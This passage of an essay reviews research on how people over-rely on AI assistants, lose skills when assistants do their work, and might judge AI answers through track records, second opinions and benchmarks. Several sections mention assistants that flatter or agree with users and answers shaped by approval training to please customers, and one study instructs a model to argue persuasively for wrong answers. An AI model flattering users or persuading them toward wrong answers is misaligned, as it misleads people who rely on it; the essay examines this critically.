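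The second figure overstates the assistant's influence, because the wrong answer was the one people tend to give anyway, and some of those who agreed with it would have made the same mistake alone. Accuracy is a better measure of the assistant's effect. People solved 45.8% of the puzzles without an assistant, 71.0% when the assistant was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The last two figures include puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

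Having the assistant also made people more confident, with an average rating of 77%, compared with 65% for people without it. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant were not reliably less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately, and they were about equally confident whether the assistant was right or wrong.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the assistant, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Participants with the time limit who used the assistant at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the assistant was right, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. They were about as likely to follow wrong answers as people with unlimited time, but when they rejected one, they more often failed to find the right answer themselves.

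Across all the experiments, which covered 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. People who were better at resisting wrong answers tended to score higher on a short intelligence test and to enjoy effortful thinking. For people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher, the odds of following a wrong answer instead of correcting it were more than four times as high. These results also fit the view that people weigh the effort of checking against its expected benefit, since people who trust an assistant expect fewer mistakes, and people who are good at puzzles can check with less effort.

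In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a chance at a $20 prize for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% for the other participants, but still followed more than half. They also followed right answers slightly more often, so they were more selective, not just more suspicious.

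Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, but someone who follows a wrong answer may have looked for a mistake and not found one. The participants also had good reason to trust ChatGPT, which can normally solve such puzzles. They didn't know that the researchers had made it give wrong answers about half the time. Shaw and Nave also treat AI as a third system of thought, alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation. *Before You Think* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) argues that this framing faces significant challenges, but the experimental results don't depend on it.

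### How surrender can raise average accuracy

In the first experiment, the assistant raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 15 when it was wrong. If it is right with probability q, the average change is 25q − 15(1 − q), which is zero when q = 15/40, or 37.5%.

A person who copied every answer would be right exactly as often as the assistant, so she would break even only if the assistant matched the 45.8% accuracy that people achieved alone. Participants broke even with a less accurate assistant because they rejected wrong answers more often than right ones.

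An assistant that was right 90% of the time would raise people's accuracy by 21 percentage points, so they would solve about 670 of 1,000 puzzles instead of 458. But they would catch fewer than a third of the assistant's 100 mistakes. They would get about 68 of those puzzles wrong, compared with about 54 if they had worked alone.

Most of the remaining mistakes would happen because people hadn't asked the assistant or had overruled it. They would get about 260 of the other 900 puzzles wrong this way. Someone who cared only about her average score should follow this assistant more often, since copying it every time would give her 900 right answers.

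These calculations assume that people would treat a good assistant as they treated one that was wrong about half the time. If they knew it was right 90% of the time, they would probably follow it more, gaining more when it was right and losing more when it was wrong. The calculations also assume that its mistakes are spread randomly across the puzzles. If it failed mainly on puzzles that people can't solve either, following it would do less harm.

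They also count every mistake as equally bad. Suppose each mistake an assistant introduces does ten times as much harm as each one it prevents, perhaps because people act on it more confidently. The assistant would then have to be right about 86% of the time to prevent as much harm as it causes.

The break-even point also depends on how well people do without help. The unrounded results give these figures:

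| Experiment | Correct without assistant | Correct when assistant is right | Correct when assistant is wrong | Break-even accuracy of assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

People who received rewards and feedback solved more puzzles on their own, so the assistant had to be better to be worth having. In the third experiment, the figures for people working without an assistant are less precise because they come from only one puzzle per person.

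### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's puzzles always required an answer, but the shop owner can admit that she doesn't know and phone an accountant. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI makes people less likely to admit that they don't know. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that online texts rarely mention and used an AI model that nearly always got them wrong.

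In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of questions when they had no AI and 3% when they could consult one. In another, access to AI reduced the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. The effect was just as strong when people saw the AI's advice without asking for it, as they do at the top of many search results. They declined to answer 1% of questions in that case, compared with 35% without AI.

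Financial incentives changed this only a little. When people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, they asked the AI less often and were right 17% of the time instead of 10%. But they still declined only 2% of the questions. In a later experiment, where people were reminded of the stakes before every question, they declined 8%.

An assistant that is almost always wrong is not typical, and stronger models often answered the same questions correctly. Participants may also have reasonably expected an AI to know about films. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how much harm assistants do overall, but they suggest that a ready answer removes much of the doubt that would otherwise make someone stop. That doubt is the main reason the shop owner would call an accountant.

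### Learning that the assistant was wrong

Shaw and Nave's third experiment combined money with feedback, so it can't show which one helped. The maze and film experiments suggest that money alone helps somewhat. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested feedback without money in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

Researchers had students answer 30 difficult questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model to argue as persuasively as it could for an answer they had chosen. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded whether the student changed her answer.

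When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 95% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 61% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

In a third experiment, with 420 students, the last question was one that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence. With feedback, the assistant that had been right on earlier questions talked 67% of students out of their correct answer, compared with 21% for the one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% for the assistant that had been right and 48% for the one that had always been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. A hint that only stated the answer was much less persuasive than a conversation.

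Trust therefore started high and fell only when students saw mistakes. Ordinary assistants aren't instructed to mislead, however, and five short conversations gave the students little experience. The students could also draw on what they knew. In their first conversation, about a question they had felt sure of, the assistant changed their minds 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On questions where they had little confidence, which are the ones people most often need help with, the assistant was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong.

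### What workers report about their own checking

Laboratory puzzles may not reflect how people behave at work, where mistakes can embarrass them or lose them a client. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people in a range of professions who used AI at work at least once a week. The respondents described 936 tasks and said whether they had thought critically about each, for example by setting clear goals, refining their request or comparing the output with other sources.

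People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more. Participants said they checked answers to improve their work, avoid bad outcomes and develop their skills. Their reasons for not checking included lack of time, a belief that it wasn't part of their job, and difficulty improving an answer in an unfamiliar field. Several of these reasons fit the cost–benefit account closely.

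The survey can't show whether this checking worked, because Lee and colleagues didn't test whether the AI's output was right. A worker who trusts the AI on a routine task and accepts its output as is may be making a good decision. The survey also doesn't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less, since people may both trust it more and think less when a task is easy.

People are also bad at reporting their own lapses, because someone who accepted an answer without noticing that she had a choice has nothing to report. Lee and colleagues recognised that critical thinking is hard to observe in oneself, so they asked about actions that reveal it. They also gave respondents examples of critical thinking beforehand, which made the questions clearer but may have led some people to remember doing more of it than they had.

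### Whether flattery earns trust

Assistants often praise users or agree with them, and people might trust them more for it. Jones and colleagues found that, of the strategies persuaders used in their experiments, flattery had the strongest association with success. But they didn't assign flattery at random, and persuaders may flatter more when the other person is already starting to agree. A better test would give everyone the same answers, some of them wrong, add praise for a random half of the participants, and compare how often each group followed the wrong answers.

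Agreement may matter more than praise. Jones and colleagues cite experiments by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people who got no feedback put more trust in advisers who confidently agreed with them. Trusting agreement is reasonable for someone who is usually right and whose adviser forms an independent opinion, but it works badly with an assistant that goes along with whatever the user suggests. If the shop owner writes, "I can deduct the van, can't I?" and such an assistant says yes, she learns nothing about the tax rules but may become more confident in both the deduction and the assistant.

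## How relying on AI affects the skills needed to judge it

An accountant who checks her AI assistant's answers less often saves time, but she also gets less practice in tax law. As she forgets some of it, she notices fewer of the assistant's mistakes, so it seems more reliable than it is and she has even less reason to check. A trainee who has had an assistant since her first day may never learn the rules. Many people fear that relying on AI will weaken the skills needed to judge it, which will lead people to rely on it more.

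In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described how automating an industrial process can weaken the skills its operators need to supervise it. She observed that engineers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable, but still leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. The engineers also expect the operators to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so operators who have only watched for years will be out of practice when they have to take over. They will also need more skill than usual, because something will have already gone wrong.

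The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand. Bainbridge warned that their successors would lack this experience. She also suggested that the systems that fail least often may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

### A simple model of the loop

Let s be the accountant's skill, measured as the share of the assistant's mistakes she would find if she checked. Let r be the share of her tax work that she leaves to the assistant without going through it herself. Each week she gains a(1 − r) from the work she does and loses dr through the work she leaves:

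change in s = a(1 − r) − dr

Her skill holds steady when the gain equals the loss, which happens at r = a/(a + d). With a = 0.01 and d = 0.02, that is one third. If she leaves a fifth of her work to the assistant, her skill rises by 0.4 percentage points a week, and if she leaves half, it falls by 0.5 points. These numbers are illustrative and would differ from skill to skill.

So far, r stays the same whatever happens to s, so there is no loop. A loop appears once she bases how much she checks on what her checks achieve. With the earlier figures of a 10% error rate, $500 per mistake and $30 per check, a check saves $50 × s on average, so it is worth its cost only while she would find more than 60% of the mistakes.

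Say she starts out able to find 80% of the mistakes and has time to check half of the work. After 40 weeks her skill has fallen to 60%. Checking is no longer worthwhile, so she leaves everything to the assistant, and her skill now falls by two points a week. After another 30 weeks she would find no mistakes, even though each decision made sense in the short term. A trainee who would find only 20% of the mistakes has no reason to start checking, so she never learns.

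Real forgetting is usually slower and less complete than this. In the model, all reliance also counts as lost practice, but an assistant can teach too. If its explanations add gr to her skill each week, the steady point becomes a/(a + d − g). With g = 0.01, she can leave half her work to the assistant without getting worse, and with g = 0.02, her skill never falls.

Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, analyse a more elaborate model of a junior researcher choosing between a quick project and a longer, more valuable one. AI helps her succeed with little skill but prevents her from learning by doing. If quick rewards tempt her and resisting them takes effort, access to AI can leave her worse off even if she doesn't use it. But they find that AI can sometimes lead her to acquire more skill, so we can't tell from theory alone whether reliance makes people less skilled.

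### Learners who can ask for the answer

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the Turkish trial mentioned earlier, which randomly gave nearly a thousand pupils at one high school an ordinary chatbot (GPT Base), a hint-based tutor (GPT Tutor) or no AI. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the trial took place in autumn 2023 in about fifty classrooms and included four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, pupils practised on problems with their notes, their textbook and any AI tool they had been given, then took an exam without any help.

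Pupils who practised with GPT Base did 48% better in practice than those who had no AI, but 17% worse in the exam, which everyone took without AI. Pupils who practised with GPT Tutor did 127% better in practice than those who had no AI, but only about as well in the exam.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that pupils often asked GPT Base for solutions and copied them, but did not think they had learned less as a result. Pupils who don't notice that they have learned less have little reason to use the tool differently.

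The trial did not prove that copying caused the lower exam scores, though that is the obvious explanation. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such trials randomise which tool people get but do not control how much of the thinking they leave to it. The exam also came straight after the practice, so it shows that pupils got less out of that practice, not that they lost a skill over months.

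In a much longer study, Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani randomly assigned more than 200 chess-club students to train for 12 weeks with one of two versions of an app. According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, both versions alerted students when a position had a particularly good move, without revealing it. If a student missed the move, the app showed and explained it. One version also had a button that revealed the best move at any time.

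Students with the button improved by 30%, and those without it by 64%. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, the button did the most harm when students used it on problems that were hard but within their ability. Using it on trivial or hopeless problems made little difference. Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that pressing it made training feel less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to games played, playing 24% fewer games would reduce a 64% gain to about 49%, so the missing games probably explain less than half of the difference.

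The gap was still there in tests some weeks after the training ended, Knowledge at Wharton reports, so the students with the button weren't just tired or distracted. But every student in the trial had some help from AI, and both groups improved. The trial shows that help on demand can slow learning, but not that anyone ended up worse than they would have been without AI.

### What programmers learned with an assistant

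In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied a skill people need to judge an assistant's work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All of them used Python regularly, but none had used Trio. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Then, without AI, everyone took a quiz that asked them to find errors in code, explain what code did and answer questions about concepts.

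The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (0.74 standard deviations). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The programmers with the assistant were not clearly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing their requests. Those without it ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably made them better at finding errors.

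Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the programmers who had the assistant by how they used it:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
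| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as the group without an assistant, which averaged 67% according to Anthropic. Those who asked it to find their errors scored worst. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and better or more curious programmers may ask better questions. With two to seven people in each row, the averages could also differ a lot in another sample. The randomised comparison shows that having the assistant reduced learning, but the table only suggests how people might avoid this.

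Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it, and let half of them use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the students who had been allowed AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others, and about 76% of this advantage remained a week later. The essays they then wrote without AI were also clearer and more relevant.

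The results probably differ because AI took over different parts of the work. The programmers needed to learn to write and correct Trio code, which the assistant could do for them. The students needed to learn facts and concepts, and AI mainly took over writing. They spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching. Students who had AI draft their essays produced better essays at first, but this advantage was gone a week later.

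People can learn a lot when they do the whole task and AI comments on it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised communicating with empathy while AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. In the model, r should therefore count only the part of the work that would have taught the user something.

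### Lost skill or less effort

Someone who does badly after losing access to an AI assistant may lack a skill, or she may just be making less effort. Effort can return within minutes, but an accountant who has forgotten tax law might need months to relearn it.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of very brief use. They randomly gave some of 1,222 American adults an AI assistant for a series of problems, removed it without warning, and compared how everyone did on three more problems. Two experiments used fractions and the third used reading comprehension. The assistant already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

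| Experiment | Solved after losing the assistant | Solved by people who never had it | Skipped after losing the assistant | Skipped by people who never had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. That left more weak participants in the group with the assistant. In the second experiment, they tested everyone beforehand without AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to six. The difference in skipping was then small enough to be due to chance.

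These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for anyone to forget how to subtract fractions. People without the assistant had warmed up by working through about a dozen problems by hand, while many in the assistant group had been copying answers. Some in the assistant group also gave up sooner. Even if they had solved all the extra problems they skipped, the gap in each experiment would have shrunk by only about half. Lack of practice, or less care on the problems they did attempt, must explain the rest.

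In the second experiment, 61% of the people with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The two groups had done about equally well beforehand, but people chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may partly reflect how much they wanted to think. Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately after removing the assistant, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Repeating the final problems a day later, with a payment for each correct answer, would help show how much of the effect depends on how hard people try.

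### Doctors who stop using AI

Students and crowd workers have little skill to lose. Researchers call experts' loss of skill deskilling, and the best-known evidence for it concerns doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. These doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI programs can mark suspicious spots on the video. Doctors measure their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

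Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a program in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the detection rate fell from 28.4% in 795 examinations to 22.4% in 648. The 95% interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations and averaged 28 years of experience.

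This observational study had no comparable group of doctors who went without AI throughout. The two sets of patients differed somewhat, for instance in how many were women. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several differences and still found lower odds of detection, but they could not adjust for everything. Zhou notes that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which strongly affects how many adenomas doctors find. More hurried examinations during a busier winter could produce a similar drop.

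Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor with decades of experience is more likely to get used to waiting for the program to mark an adenoma than to forget within three months what one looks like. Zhou cites an experiment in which people's eyes moved over less of the picture when the program was running. HMP Global Learning Network reports that Budzyń and colleagues wrote of "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour". Their colleague Marcin Romańczyk suspected overreliance, according to Fortune (2025). If the cause is a habit of looking less carefully, detection might recover soon after the program is permanently removed.

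A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues had contrasting results. It followed 53 doctors over three years and 4,712 examinations, some with AI and some without. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, while those with low rates neither improved nor got clearly worse. This study was also observational and also lacked a group of doctors who never used AI, so the better doctors might have improved even faster without it.

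The adenoma rate may also be a poor measure of the skill that matters. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East point out that the Japanese doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of examinations without AI and only 0.7% with it. They suggest that the program may draw attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura answers that these percentages represent only 31 and 16 cancers, which averaged about two centimetres. He thinks a program is unlikely to make doctors miss growths that large, so the two groups of patients probably differed. He agrees that researchers need larger and longer studies.

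The Polish and Japanese results are compatible. Doctors might search less carefully in the first months and later adapt, or the effect might depend on how a hospital trains them and how often they work without the program. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence up to August 2026 and treats the Polish result as a signal that needs confirmation.

### Telling real news from fake

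Telling truth from falsehood is closer to the skill people need to judge an assistant than the narrow skill of spotting adenomas is. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested it at MIT over four weeks. Their 67 participants attended three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, they judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot that could search the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items on their own.

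The chatbot raised people's accuracy on the items they discussed with it by about 21 percentage points. But by the fourth week, their accuracy on the new items at the end of the session was 15.3 points lower than at the start of the study. Almost all of the decline came from fake items, which people increasingly took to be real.

This result may not show a loss of skill. If people had lost skill, they should also have done worse at the start of the next session, before talking to the chatbot. Accuracy at that point fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, and the interval runs from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, so there may have been no decline at all. Rani and colleagues suggest that people recovered between sessions and that tiredness or short-term dependence explains part of the result. The study also had no group that judged the same items for four weeks without a chatbot, and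 people in such a group might have become bored and careless too.

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory found no decline. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), 80 people improved their accuracy from about 60% to 90% while talking to the chatbot, then returned to 60% on new items without it. In both studies, people corrected particular beliefs but didn't learn how to spot new fakes. This is discouraging because the chatbot gave them evidence and reasons as well as verdicts.

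Some participants thought they had learned, although the group as a whole had not improved. Rani and colleagues compared what people wrote in the first and last sessions, and classed 27% as having gone from sceptical of the AI to confident in it. One of them wrote at first that the AI had taught him nothing and cited no sources, and a month later that it had taught him to compare several credible sources.

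### Whether reliance feeds itself

The randomised experiments show fairly well that people learn less when an assistant does the part of a task they needed to practise. The evidence that experts lose existing skills is much weaker, because it rests mainly on one study that compared two periods.

For the loop to continue, less skilled people must miss more of the assistant's mistakes. Comparisons between people support this well. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who knew a problem well judged the AI's answer far better than those who didn't. The lower scores that Shen and Tamkin found on questions about errors also suggest this. It is reasonable to infer that people who lose skill through reliance would accept more of the AI's wrong answers, but none of these experiments first reduced people's skill in this way and then tested whether they did.

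The loop also requires falling skill to increase reliance. In the chess trial, students pressed the button about five times per game in the first week and 11 times in the last. But they were getting better at chess, so declining skill can't explain the increase. Many students, including stronger players, pressed it even though they knew it would hurt their learning. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get used to answers in seconds may come to find ordinary effort unusually hard, and so ask for help sooner. They did not test this explanation, but it would let reliance grow even if skill stayed the same.

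Temptation plays a part in people's use of AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the second despite stricter instructions. They were paid online workers with an interest in finishing quickly, so these results are weak evidence about whether they could have managed without it.

Surveys can't resolve whether using AI weakens skills. Shen and Tamkin cite one by Gerlich in which frequent AI users had weaker critical-thinking skills, and a study of a programming course in which weaker students were more likely to ask AI for help. If weaker students use AI more, frequent users will have lower scores on average even if AI harms nobody. The same correlation would appear if AI lowered skill, or if both happened, as in the loop.

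A convincing test of whether reliance on AI and loss of skill reinforce each other would take a year or more. Researchers could give a random half of a firm's new accountants an AI assistant, test everyone's accounting skills without it every few months, and record how often those who had it checked its answers. They could also plant a few mistakes in those answers and correct them before they reached a client. If reliance and loss of skill do reinforce each other, the accountants who lost the most skill should later check less and miss more of the planted mistakes.

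### When a lost skill matters

One objection is that people have given up skills before and been better off. Few adults can still do long division quickly, but they rarely need to because they have calculators. Shen and Tamkin themselves mention that accounting software freed professionals from raw calculation, so they could look for better tax strategies. Perhaps judging tax answers will also become a skill that people rarely need.

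This is right when checking is no longer worth the effort. With an assistant that was wrong only 3% of the time, the accountant already had good reason to stop checking, so she would lose nothing by forgetting how. As assistants improve, the same will be true of more skills.

But this depends on the error rate staying at 3%. Unlike a calculator, which will multiply as accurately next year as it does today, an assistant may make more errors when the tax law changes or a client's affairs are unusual, and the accountant would need some of her old skill to notice. She might keep enough of that skill by checking a small sample of answers, just as people who can't do long division can still see that a total is ten times too high.

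People who depend on a tool also need it to be available. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. If both results are taken at face value, AI adds eight percentage points when it is on, and getting used to it takes away six when it is off. Doctors would then find more adenomas overall as long as they used AI in more than about 43% of examinations. The loss would be acceptable in a hospital with the program in every room, but not in one with a single program for five rooms. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may overstate the benefit, because using AI may already have made the doctors worse at working without it. An autopilot can fail in mid-flight, and Bastani and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator advised pilots to use it less so that they would stay able to fly without it.

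Some skills also matter because people need them to learn others. Liu and colleagues argue that a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even though a calculator can do them. An adult who already knows algebra can let her skill with fractions fade. Similarly, a senior accountant risks less than a trainee by handing routine tax returns to AI, because she has already done thousands and learned from them what a suspicious figure looks like.

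Parts of a skill can also differ in how much they matter for judging AI. Shen and Tamkin left questions about writing code out of their quiz because programmers can easily look up the exact wording of a command. They consider finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts more important for supervising AI. But people have usually learned to find errors by writing code and making mistakes. If they stop writing code, someone will have to teach them these other skills in another way, perhaps with exercises that contain deliberate errors.

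The shop owner never knew any tax law, so she has no such skill to lose. But she still depends on accountants having it, because she would call one if she doubted the assistant's answer about her van. If accountants lose their skill, or their trainees never acquire it, she may get the same wrong answer from the accountant as from the assistant.

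## What can stand in for the user's own judgement

The shop owner can't judge the answer she has, and the accountant she might ask could be losing the skill to judge it. She still has to decide whether to claim for the van. Philosophers have discussed this problem since Plato, whose Socrates wondered whether a man could tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other.

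Hardwig called a layperson's trust in an expert blind because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that the layperson can still have reasons to believe that the expert's reasons are good. These can come from the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, and the experts' credentials, interests, biases and track records. Goldman had human experts in mind, and some of this evidence is worth much less when the expert is an AI system.

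### Goldman's evidence, applied to an assistant

Goldman calls a step in an expert's argument esoteric if only people in the field can check it, and exoteric if a layperson can. Most steps are esoteric, but the shop owner can check the exoteric ones, such as whether the assistant used the right price for the van and whether the web page it cites exists. She could also ask a second assistant to attack the first one's answer. Goldman thinks a layperson learns something even from a debate she can't fully follow, if one side keeps rebutting the other and gets no rebuttal in return. But he warns against relying on quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give them too. Assistants reply quickly and smoothly on every subject, and they can usually find something to say against a sound objection as well as a bad one.

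Credentials are weaker evidence of competence for AI systems than for people. An accountant had to study the whole subject to pass her exams, so her certificate is evidence that she can also answer many questions the examiners never asked. A language model that passes the same exams may still fail on a closely related question, as Vafa and colleagues showed.

Interests are often the easiest thing for a layperson to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An assistant's developer wants satisfied customers, and training on approval can make the assistant's answers serve that interest, even though the assistant earns no commission on the van. Goldman adds that a bias is much harder to spot when a whole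 field shares it. Most leading assistants come from companies that want satisfied customers, so the shop owner won't discover this bias by comparing assistants.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of all. Laypeople can sometimes check an expert's answer later, even if they couldn't judge it when she gave it. In Goldman's terms, an esoteric statement, which only specialists can assess, can become exoteric, so that anyone can assess it. In 2000 only a specialist could say whether a solar eclipse would be visible from Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see for themselves. A person who can't repair an air conditioner can still tell when it works again. If somebody is right often enough in such cases, she must know something that other people don't, and a layperson can then reasonably trust the people she trains or recommends.

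Judging by track record works better for AI than for people in one respect. Millions of users put questions to the same program, so it can build up a far longer record than any accountant could. But the record is only useful for questions that somebody eventually settles. It also covers only one version of the program, and a new version may do worse on some questions.

Using any of these signs well takes some knowledge of the field. The shop owner would have to know which exams matter for tax advice and which of the assistant's past successes resemble her own case.

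### What a second assistant adds

Asking another assistant is quick and usually free. If both say she can deduct the van, she will probably feel more confident. Goldman explains when that added confidence is justified.

Let H be the claim that she can deduct it, and let X and Y be two advisers who both assert H. X's opinion supports H to the extent that X is more likely to assert H when it is true than when it is false. The strength of this evidence is the ratio P(X asserts H | H) / P(X asserts H | not H). Y's agreement multiplies it by a second ratio:

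P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is true) / P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is false)

If Y repeats whatever X says, the probability that Y agrees is 1 whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of a guru's followers, however many there are. Y also adds nothing if it follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as it does so equally often whether X is right or wrong. For Y's agreement to count, Y must have some chance of noticing a mistake that X has missed.

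Suppose two assistants each answer 1,000 yes-or-no tax questions and each gets 900 right. If their errors are independent, the second assistant will also be wrong on about 10 of the 100 questions that the first got wrong. But suppose both learned from the same outdated web pages, and share 80 of their 100 mistakes:

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 880 |
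| Both wrong | 10 | 80 |
| They disagree | 180 | 40 |
| Agreed answers that are right | 98.8% | 91.7% |

If two assistants make errors independently, their agreement raises the chance that the answer is right from 90% to almost 99%, but if they share the same errors, it adds less than two percentage points. A third assistant that had learned from the same pages would add even less.

Language models share errors. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

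The shop owner therefore gains more from a second assistant when it contradicts the first than when it agrees. In the example, each assistant is right in half of the disagreements, so she has good reason to phone an accountant when they differ. Disagreement will alert her to 90 of the first assistant's 100 mistakes if the two assistants' errors are independent, but to only 20 if they share most of their errors. She can make the second opinion more independent by having the other assistant reach its answer in a different way, for example by using only the tax office's current guidance, without seeing the first answer.

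### Benchmarks, certificates and paid reviewers

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers. Experts have to write and check them, but anyone can then read the score. Having an independent organisation run the test removes some of the bias of a company grading its own product. The score can still be misleading if the questions have leaked into the training data.

Even a perfect benchmark gives only an average. Suppose an assistant correctly answers 891 of 900 routine tax questions and 59 of 100 that involve mixed use or recent changes in the law. The shop owner reads that it is 95% accurate overall, but the relevant figure for her question about the van is 59%. She can't correct for this because she doesn't know that mixed use makes the question hard.

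*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) centres on this gap, arguing that a source can be reliable on average and still give a user no adequate grounds for relying on one particular answer. The paper says that to provide such grounds, a system would also have to show the limits of its competence, let her inspect and contest the basis of the answer, and take her own knowledge seriously. This framework is normative, and the paper leaves open how to measure whether a system meets it.

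Regulators of medical AI restrict the question a program may answer, which narrows the gap between its competence and the user's ability to judge it. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for eye damage caused by diabetes. Staff at an ordinary doctor's practice photograph the patient's retinas, and the program either refers her to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. No specialist has to read the pictures. In a trial with 900 patients, the program detected about 87% of the cases it was meant to find and correctly cleared about 90% of the other patients.

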